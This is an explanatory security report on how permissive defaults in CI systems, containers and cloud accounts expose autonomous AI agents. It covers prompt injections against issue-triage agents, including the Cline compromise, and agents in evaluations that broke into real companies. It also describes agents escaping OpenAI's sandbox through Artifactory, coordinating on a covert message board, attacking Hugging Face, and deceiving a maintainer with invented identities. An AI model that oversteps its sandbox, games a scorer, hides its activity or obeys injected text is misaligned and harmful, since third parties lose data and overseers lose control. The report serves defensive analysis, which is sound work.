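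The newer event is safe as long as the job never runs the stranger's code. Some workflows fetch and run that code, often to test it against a private service. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) gives examples from the Python Software Foundation's experience. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, after a token leaked through Trivy, a compromised security scanner. The security company StepSecurity traced Trivy's compromise to a `pull_request_target` workflow.

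GitHub has tightened the `pull_request_target` event three times in about a year. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from 8 December 2025 the workflow would always come from the repository's default branch, which keeps outdated versions on other branches from running. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) changed checkout, the standard step that copies code onto the runner, so that it refuses a fork's code in these jobs unless the owner sets an option whose name includes "unsafe". GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that from that date the event would be blocked in all public repositories unless the owner explicitly allows it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

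None of these changes restricts the triage agent, because its job starts when someone opens an issue. A stranger who reports a bug can still start a job that has access to secrets.

### The runner and what it keeps

By default, GitHub's checkout action saves the job's token on the runner's disk so that later steps can push changes. Mozilla's *GitHub/Repository Security/GitHub Workflows & Actions* tells its developers to turn this off. If the setting stays on, a team that keeps the token out of the agent's environment variables may still leave it in a file the agent can read.

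Each GitHub-hosted runner is a new virtual machine that GitHub destroys after the job, so any software an agent installs is deleted with it. But the runner's outbound network access is open by default. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security, recommends adding a separate tool to monitor and restrict outbound traffic.

A company can also run jobs on its own machines, called self-hosted runners. These usually have access to internal networks, and unless the company replaces them after each job, they keep files and credentials from earlier jobs. A deceived agent could leave a program there for the next job. OWASP advises against using self-hosted runners with public repositories, where anyone can propose code that may run on the company's machines.

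The cache is the one thing that hosted runners pass from job to job. It stores downloaded packages so that later jobs do not have to fetch them again, and workflows on the default branch share it. A job with few permissions can therefore influence one with more permissions that runs files from the cache. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, jobs started by that event now have read-only access to the shared cache unless the workflow's author opts out. The guide describes this protection only for that event, so a team should check whether it also covers jobs that start from issues.

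| Type of access | What applies by default | What the owner has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Job token | Every job gets one. It is read-only in newer organisations and can often write in older ones | Write permission in the workflow file, or the permissive setting |
| Secrets | Jobs from forks get none, but jobs from issues and comments can use them | Which secrets to store and name in the workflow. In private repositories, whether forks get them too |
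| A fork's code in a job with secrets | Current versions of checkout refuse it | The override, or another way of fetching the code |
| Token on disk | Checkout keeps it there | Turning this off |
| Egress | Open on hosted runners | A filter |
| Machine | A new virtual machine for each job | A self-hosted runner |

### Adding an agent to the job

GitHub's rules for safe workflows depend on separating code from data. Its guide tells maintainers that a job with secrets should only inspect a stranger's code "as data" and never run it. An ordinary labelling script can easily treat an issue as data, because nothing in the issue changes the script's instructions. But a language model receives the issue and its own instructions as text in the same prompt. If the model also has access to a command line, a sentence in a bug report can cause it to run a command.

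A prompt injection in text from strangers can make an agent reveal any secrets it has and, if its token has write access, change the repository. Making the token read-only doesn't protect the secrets, which may give access to other systems. Blocking outbound network traffic helps only partly, because the agent can still put a secret in the public comment it is supposed to post. An ordinary release job also combines secrets with write access, but outsiders have much less opportunity to influence it because it doesn't read their messages.

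The usual solution is to split the work into two jobs. The first runs the agent on the issue with as few credentials as possible and proposes a comment. The second, which doesn't use a model, checks the proposed comment and posts it. The first job still needs access to the model, which in many workflows requires an API key, itself a secret.

### Aikido's findings

Many projects have run agents in a single CI job that placed the text of issues or pull requests in the agent's prompt and gave the agent tools and powerful tokens. *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report by Daelman from the security company Aikido, described this pattern and also found it in pipelines on GitLab, another code-hosting and CI service.

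Google used an AI agent to sort new issues in the repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. The sorting agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. Aikido showed, in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, that a malicious issue could make the agent publish its secrets using only its ordinary tools for reading and editing issues. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

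Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but it does not name them or say how many it examined. It also sells a product that finds such workflows, and it had confirmed in only some of the cases that an attack would work. The Gemini CLI test is much stronger evidence than the count because it shows that the problem existed at a company with plenty of security expertise.

The GitHub versions of two popular agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have a safer default. They run only if the person who triggers them has write access to the repository. This excludes strangers, but in a large company many people may have write access, and all of them can start workflows by default (GitHub, 2026). Codex also gives up administrator rights on the runner by default.

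Owners can open either agent to everyone with one setting, which Daelman calls extremely dangerous in the case of Claude Code. A team would be tempted to do this for a job like public triage, because most people who report bugs do not have write access. Some risk remains even with the restriction in place, because an agent that a maintainer starts on a stranger's issue still reads what the stranger wrote.

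### The Cline compromise

On 21 December 2025, Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installs, began letting anyone with a GitHub account start its triage agent by opening an issue. The agent had access to a command line. The security researcher Adnan Khan described the consequences in *Clinejection* in February 2026.

Cline had limited the triage job's token, and the only secret in the job was the key for the model. But the job shared a cache with the workflows that published nightly test versions. Those workflows held publishing tokens for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and for two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension. The same tokens could publish normal releases. Someone who took control of the triage agent could therefore get malicious code to developers whose copies of Cline update automatically. A reviewer who checked only the triage job's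 permissions would have missed this risk.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. The company acted on 9 February, the day he published his findings. It removed the agent, stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows and replaced credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on users' machines. According to The Hacker News (2026), the version was available for about eight hours, and the incident did not affect the editor extensions. Cline released a clean version, revoked the right token and switched its npm publishing to short-lived credentials.

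Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in publishing jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the triage agent the intruder's most obvious way in but does not rule out another, and nobody has confirmed the route.

Most of the weaknesses were Cline's own choices, including the open trigger, the command line and the use of cached files in a publishing job. The main default was the shared cache, which Khan says any workflow could write to, even one that never used caching. Narrowing the job token was good practice, but it did not restrict access to the cache.

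### Changing an issue after approval

GitHub's Copilot agent writes code and proposes it in a pull request. A maintainer had to assign an issue to Copilot before it began, which should have kept strangers from instructing it. The earlier *Copilot or Coconspirator*, also on Khan's site, explains that an attacker could change the issue just after the maintainer assigned it. A pull request to the branch Copilot created could also start a workflow with access to secrets. GitHub closed that second route on 22 May 2025, and its December change to `pull_request_target` restricted it further.

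The maintainer in this case approved a harmless issue, and the agent then read a different one. Approval protects a team only if the agent works from the exact text the approver saw.

### Restrictions in agent products

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent now starts with tighter limits than an ordinary job. It can push to only one branch and cannot merge its own work. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the person who requested the work cannot approve the resulting pull request, so a second person has to review it where the repository requires approval. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as comments that do not appear on the page, before passing a user's input to the agent. This makes an injection easier for people to spot, but it does not remove visible instructions.

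GitHub treats Copilot's pull requests like those of an outside contributor, so workflows do not run on them until a person with write access approves. Without this approval step, Copilot's code could run in a job that has secrets. Waiting for approval also delays tests. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting, introduced in March, that lets administrators remove the requirement. According to RunsOn, a company that sells runners, a similar approval rule has applied since June 2026 to pull requests that any workflow opens with its job token. The rule therefore covers other agents that open pull requests this way.

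Copilot also has a firewall, which is on by default. It allows connections to GitHub and to a recommended list of sites, mainly public sources of software packages and container images. When it blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that made the request. Kubernetes' standard network policies do not give maintainers such a record.

The firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its command line, not MCP tool servers or the setup steps that run before the agent begins. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it. The recommended allowlist also lets the agent install packages published by strangers.

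Each repository's administrators can turn the firewall off or add sites to the allowlist unless the organisation prevents them. GitHub gave organisations central control of these settings in April 2026, but left the decision with each repository by default to preserve existing behaviour (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*). An organisation that wants the firewall on in every repository has to change that default.

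These restrictions apply to a coding agent. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in October 2026, is a closer fit for triage. By default, the agent has a read-only token and requests a comment or label, and a separate job with narrow write access carries out the request. GitHub calls these requests "safe outputs" and presents them as a defence against prompt injection.

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover write permissions a team grants directly or custom jobs it adds. If the company used the product for its triage agent without such additions, a prompt injection could still produce a false or offensive comment, but the agent's token could not change the code. The comment could contain anything the agent had read, so the company would need to keep passwords and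 private data out of the agent's job.

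## What have agents done with access nobody meant to give them?

In the Cline attack, an outsider probably had to deceive an agent before it did any damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported incidents in which nobody deceived the agents. The agents were trying to pass tests, and when the intended method failed, some used whatever else they could reach. Some broke into real companies' systems, and one tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

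All of these tests measured hacking skill. The testers had asked the agents to break into something and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent, such as the bug-triage agent, would do the same without being told to attack anything. But they do show in unusual detail what access determined agents found and how it came to be there.

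### The open connection in Irregular's tests

Anthropic ran capture-the-flag challenges, like the ones OpenAI had given o1-preview, in test environments built by Irregular, a security company that makes them for AI developers. Anthropic stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the machines did have internet access because of a misconfiguration that neither company noticed until July.

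After OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own models on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. It found three incidents across six runs and reported them on 30 July. In August, Anthropic came across a group of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Harm |
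|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software | 15 real systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the fictional one | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |
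| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task | Broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no more severe than the others |

Anthropic tried to contact the three companies from its July report but could reach only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe.

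OpenAI's models got online from Irregular's environment too. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate at which Claude misused an open connection could be far higher. The total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not report in how many of them the connection was actually open.

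Both developers attribute the access to a misconfiguration. Neither explains which setting was wrong, or whether somebody opened the connection or nobody closed it. In the second case, a permissive default may have been part of the cause, since an ordinary Docker container can reach the internet unless the deployer prevents it. No agent had to exploit a vulnerability to get online. The companies Claude attacked did have weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that did not require a login.

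### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, and an alignment failure is one in which the model's own dispositions lead it to do something its developers do not want. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so it thought they were arguably reasonable to believe that everything was simulated. But it acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

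A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still listed a failure of operational security, but added two alignment failures. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September Anthropic called these biased reasoning and recklessness. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's written reasoning.

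The September assessment rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript after editing the evidence it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

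Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of what was off limits might have prevented much of the harm from a model like this, while Mythos 5 seems to have needed a barrier that blocked its access.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat optimistic because the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the transcript in later experiments, the model continued its attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

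Anthropic's later account is more convincing than its first because Anthropic tested what changed the models' behaviour instead of relying on their stated reasons. The later account does not make the open connection less important. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it admits that it had largely relied on that one layer of defence. The connection gave the models the opportunity to do harm, and their dispositions affected how much they did. In a simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A deployer who expects better models to make up for an open network would still be taking a considerable risk.

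### Deliberate internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access in tests where they had to break into a simulated network. It wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI ran the tests 122 times with seven models in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

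Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the runs were not fully independent, because agents found and used things that earlier agents had left online. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI notes that in several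 cases the outcome depended on an alert human, and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate and telling them how to reuse its accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public view. The testers had not given GPT-5.6 Sol this token, so a review of the credentials in its environment would not have found it. GPT-5.6 Sol could use the token only because it had open internet access.

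AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named several systems as out of scope, but it had not told them what they were allowed to do on the internet. It had made internet access standard in its cyber tests when models were less capable, and it concedes that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Nobody had misconfigured the network, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. The access therefore worked much like a permissive default, except that it came from AISI's own practice and not from a vendor. AISI now intends to require a justification whenever it grants internet access.

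The task itself was also misconfigured. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it, because agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions.

Blocking internet access completely would have prevented the incident, but the agents needed it for their tools. A list of approved sites would have left a gap if the tools came from GitHub, because the agent could have used the same permitted connection to propose its malicious code there. AISI would have needed a filter that allowed downloads but blocked posts, or an explicit rule backed by someone watching the run. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

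### OpenAI's shared package store

The incident at OpenAI began with much narrower access. OpenAI ran many of its research agents in containers without direct access to the internet. The agents often needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal installation of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, which could fetch packages from outside for them. By design, many of the workloads used the same Artifactory credential.

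On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It had no way to open them, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent spent a long time looking for a solution, then attacked Artifactory, one of the few tools it had, to try to get online. The attack failed but left a file in Artifactory. In 2024, the o1-preview model had also turned to the surrounding infrastructure when its task was broken.

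Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the package store as a message board. The shared credential let them write to the store, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

OpenAI, not a vendor, chose to use a shared credential, but researchers starting a new workload got it without requesting it. It also gave agents more access than the task required, since an agent that installs packages has no obvious need to leave files for other agents. OpenAI does not say whether Artifactory's own defaults contributed to this.

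By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test found another flaw, which let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. Security monitoring raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept going until the store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

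A new message board appeared the next day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research later examined what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents could post messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As they understand it, Artifactory is not designed to keep its users from communicating. Limiting the agents to the access they needed to install software was therefore not enough to isolate them from one another.

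The shared credential was only partly responsible for what followed. It made the first message board and the June takeover possible. While that board existed, OpenAI trained the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had withdrawn the credential from new workloads before the attack began.

### Getting out

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, which had an outside connection. OpenAI says the flaw was previously unknown, so Artifactory's developer, JFrog, had not been able to fix it.

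Stricter defaults alone would not have prevented this. The containers had no direct internet access, which is stricter than the Docker or Kubernetes default, and the block worked when the agent tested it. The weakness was in Artifactory, a service the agents were supposed to use. OpenAI could have avoided this route with a different design, such as copying in a fixed set of packages beforehand, but many tasks would then have been harder to run. It has since removed Artifactory from that research environment.

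Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on either GPT-5.6 Sol or an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence.

### Standing access at Hugging Face

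The agents entered Hugging Face using both leaked credentials and software flaws. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials, all with write access to the platform, in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Agents then uploaded datasets that exploited vulnerabilities in how Hugging Face processed them. The agents first obtained credentials from a production machine's environment and later ran their own commands, eventually on 41 production workers.

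On 27 July, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a forensic account of an intrusion by AI agents. According to trackr.live's analysis of the account, *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), nearly every step after the initial entry relied on credentials that the systems were built to accept or permissions they had already granted. The agents went from running code in one pod to administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

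Much of the damage came from two kinds of standing access. One was in Amazon's Kubernetes service, which under some of its defaults lets a pod use the identity of the node it runs on. This let an agent that controlled a pod take the node's cloud credentials.

The other was a credential for a connector, part of the tool through which Hugging Face manages access to its Kubernetes clusters. A service-account token on a compromised worker gave access to the secret that contained this credential. The credential had full administrator rights, and Hugging Face had used it across clusters. According to OpenAI, an agent used it to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. trackr.live cites Hugging Face as saying that the agent gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

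The accounts do not always settle whether a default or somebody's choice was at fault:

| What the agents used | Kind of weakness | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Artifactory | Vulnerability, unknown until the agents found it | Nothing important for the first step out |
| Credential shared by OpenAI's workloads | OpenAI's deliberate design | Whether Artifactory's defaults made it broader |
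| Flaws in dataset processing at Hugging Face | Vulnerability | Whether Hugging Face had left the processing too open by choice |
| Machine credentials within reach of pods | Default or misconfiguration | How Hugging Face set up its machines |
| Token that could read the connector's secret | Probably a misconfiguration, since a standard service account cannot read secrets | Whether the permission came with installed software |
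| Connector credential with administrator rights | Misconfiguration, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec | Whether the tool was set up this way by default |

With this access, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, cloud accounts and internal messaging. One Kubernetes secret held 136 keys. The agents also copied some private datasets. They changed a private code repository and started a job in its CI system, but none of this reached a release. Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets in its first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and said it had verified that its published software was clean.

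*The agent was cheating on a test*, by the security company Anzenna, lists several controls that worked. The most relevant is the cloud policy on the machines' role, which blocked every request that would have changed something. In Anzenna's words, the agent got "a map, not control". The machine credentials were exposed, but somebody had kept their permissions narrow enough to limit what anyone who took them could do.

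The agents also showed some restraint. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that the agent sent every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the action. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Neither fact is very reassuring, because an automated attacker can fail thousands of times and still get in with one working credential.

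### The agent that narrower permissions stopped

One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the attack on a different Hugging Face worker and obtained that machine's temporary credentials, which let it read information about its own node and pod. Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets.

Both agents had broken into a production machine through the same kind of flaw, but the internal research model got much further because the credential it tried next, a worker's service-account token, could read the connector's secret. This difference is useful evidence for least privilege.

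The comparison is imperfect because the agents ran on different models and OpenAI does not say whether the GPT-5.6 agent also tried a service-account token. The narrow credential stopped one agent, but it did not protect Hugging Face as a whole, because the broad credential was still available to hundreds of other agents that were sharing what they found.

On 19 July, in activity separate from the Hugging Face attack, agents inside OpenAI's own systems used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of an Artifactory container and take over its node. From there they gained administrator rights on a Kubernetes cluster. Using cloud credentials they obtained, they read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets management service, including some that belonged to its security monitoring tool. Patching would have removed the kernel flaw, but the credentials gave the agents further access that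 was already in place. OpenAI does not say how much of that access came from defaults.

In another run that day, agents found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. They used these to make themselves administrators again. An agent can inherit access that no human set up. Agents in AISI's tests similarly picked up accounts from earlier agents.

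### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments. The figures support the first factor. The hacking test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

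Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked, which fits what Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues found about agents whose first attempts fail. An agent with a broken task has nothing else to try, so it will probably test more of its surroundings than a normal user or program would.

OpenAI says the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for solutions to their tasks. But the outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained each answer legitimately. Hundreds of agents attacked the company partly to get around this check, which, as far as the reviewers know, OpenAI had never implemented.

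The review has its own limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without saying so. Their account of the agents' motives still seems stronger than OpenAI's brief one, because it draws on the agents' reasoning and messages in much more detail.

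Like Anthropic, OpenAI now treats its models' behaviour as part of the cause. It found that they had learned during training to look for unintended tools, especially when the expected ones did not work. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser ran with root privileges, and used them to change the post. It received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reports that such probing increased during a training run that helped produce the model behind the attack.

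The browser's root access was a minor excess privilege that many containers have by default. Removing it would have made that task impossible, and the agent might have looked for another workaround. But leaving it in place taught the model that searching for extra access is worthwhile. Permissive settings in training environments may therefore do lasting harm even if the agent can't reach anything valuable at the time.

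In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat, then put it in simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

Better-behaved models would clearly help. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. That result is preliminary and comes from tests designed after the incident, and a model that seldom looks for extra access can still find some if a company runs it often enough. Conversely, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security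 controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both companies have since tightened their isolation, monitoring and training. But the machine credentials and the connector at Hugging Face belonged to neither company, and changing OpenAI's models would not have stopped another attacker from using them.

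## Which defaults matter most when the workload is an autonomous model?

For most agents, the defaults that matter most are probably open outbound network access and cloud credentials that any process on the machine can obtain. Running as root in the container and sharing the host's kernel matter less. This ranking is a judgement, and several entries would rank differently in a company with different software, older accounts or a more capable model.

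### How an agent differs from a fixed program

An engineer can predict fairly well what a fixed program will do from its code or past behaviour. A language model is much harder to predict this way. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), it "represents all possible programs at once", because it can compute so many different functions.

An agent can also search for other credentials when its own don't work, whereas an ordinary deployment script would stop with an error message. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch, searched unrelated files and found an API token. PocketOS had created the token to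 add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete stored data. PocketOS founder Jer Crane says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the hosting provider, Railway, gave no warning of this. PocketOS later recovered the data.

Agents can also combine separate kinds of access. Microsoft (2026) describes an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data across the systems and take a combination of actions that nobody authorised. A conventional program could do this only if somebody had written code to connect the systems.

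An agent whose first attempt fails will often try something more powerful. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* gave agents several tools, each sufficient for the task, and simulated temporary faults, such as connection errors, in the weaker ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 started with an over-privileged tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios. In 13 more, it switched to one after trying one weaker tool, and in another 35 after trying two. About nine-tenths of the cases in which it used an over-privileged tool came after a failure. Across the models, infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates of over-privileged tool use, perhaps because troubleshooting makes powerful operations look legitimate.

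Finally, the text an agent reads can change what it does. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains why this makes an old default in GitHub Actions dangerous. Everything in a job runs in one trust domain, where any component can reach the others' secrets. GitHub calls this "a feature for deterministic automation" because it allows broad access and good performance. But an agent that reads strangers' text can be tricked into exposing everything in the job.

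### Five criteria

Reach comes first: what the agent can read, change or set off through the default, including actions that another system carries out for it.

A default also matters more if it gives access without a software flaw, because the agent can then use that access on every run. An agent that relies on a flaw has to find it and be able to exploit it, and loses access once somebody patches it.

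In this section, how common a default is means how many deployments would have it if nobody changed anything. Vendors' overall figures help little in estimating this. *Why AI Agents Need Least Privilege Too*, from Sonrai Security, which sells a remedy, reports that 92% of cloud identities are overprivileged, but a figure that covers nearly all identities doesn't show which defaults are more common than others.

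The next criterion is whether use of the access looks normal in logs, since a security team can't stop misuse it doesn't recognise. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Even a complete record of tool calls may not establish whether a call was legitimate. Microsoft warns that logs can show which tool an agent used without showing who authorised the action or under what role.

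The last criterion is whether the company can undo the harm. It can replace a leaked password and may be able to restore deleted files from a backup, but it cannot make published customer records private again.

The ranking depends mainly on how much access a default gives an agent and whether the agent must exploit a flaw to get it. How common a default is counts for less, because one that opens almost nothing does little harm even if it is widespread.

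### The ranking

| Rank and default | Reach | Needs a software flaw? | How common | Looks normal in logs? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open egress | Any internet address | No | Standard in Docker, Kubernetes and GitHub's hosted runners | Often, because most jobs make web requests | Not once private data has left |
| 2. Ambient cloud credentials | Whatever the machine's role allows | No | Varies with the cloud and the age of the account | Yes, because legitimate software makes the same requests | Deletions sometimes, disclosures no |
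| 3. Wildcard roles | Every resource of a type, sometimes across an account | No | Found in starter tools and installed software | Yes, because the policy permits the action | Deletions sometimes, disclosures no |
| 4. Write-capable CI tokens | One repository, and everyone who uses its releases | No | Mainly older GitHub organisations | Fairly, though changes to code leave a history | Code yes, released software only partly |
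| 5. Mounted Kubernetes tokens | Almost nothing until someone binds a role to the account | No | Nearly every pod | Not in a pod that has no reason to call the API | Depends on the role |
| 6. Root in the container | The container and any writable shared folder | Not inside, usually yes to get out | Any image that names no other user | Yes, inside the container | Usually, by replacing the container |
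| 7. Shared kernel | The machine and every container on it | Yes | Every plain container | Less so, because an exploit often does something unusual | The machine yes, disclosures no |

Open egress ranks first because it can cause harm on its own, as it did in Irregular's test environments. It also makes most of the other defaults worse, because it lets the agent send out anything it can read.

The second and third entries are closely related because the ambient credential gives the agent access to an identity, and the role determines what that identity can do. A machine credential is nearly harmless if its role is narrow, and even a wildcard role is no danger to the company if no agent can assume it.

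Some evidence supports putting the credential first. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* grouped its scenarios by the kind of excess privilege available. GPT-5.2 overreached in 14.4% of cases when the excess was higher authority, such as administrator access, and in 2.0% when it was wider scope, meaning more users or systems. Most of the other models showed a similar gap. An agent acting on its own may therefore be more likely to use a stronger credential than to access other teams' resources. An attacker who controls the agent has no such preference, so a company that worries mainly about prompt injection could reasonably swap the two entries.

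For a company whose software updates itself on customers' machines, a write-capable CI token would be the most important default, because a change to one repository could reach every machine. The Cline attack spread unwanted software in roughly this way, though it used a publishing token. For a repository of internal documentation, the same CI token might be among the least important defaults.

The mounted Kubernetes token's rank depends most on the permissions it has been given. Nearly every pod has one, but it comes fifth because it permits almost nothing by itself. If someone binds a broad role to its service account, it ranks alongside the cloud credentials. At Hugging Face, a worker's token could read the secret that led to administrator rights on several clusters.

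Cloud credentials would move to first place in an old Google Cloud organisation where the default account still has the Editor role. They would fall below CI tokens in a company that has already given its machines narrow roles. The shared kernel would matter more if the model were better at hacking or if more unrelated workloads ran on each machine. A business that runs different customers' agents on the same machine should probably put it first, because one escape could expose all of those customers.

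### Practitioners who rank the risks differently

Oso, which sells authorisation software, advises companies in its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) to restrict modifying, deleting and exporting before read-only access. By that standard, a CI token with write access would be a higher priority than a read-only cloud role. Open egress would remain a high priority because it allows data to be exported.

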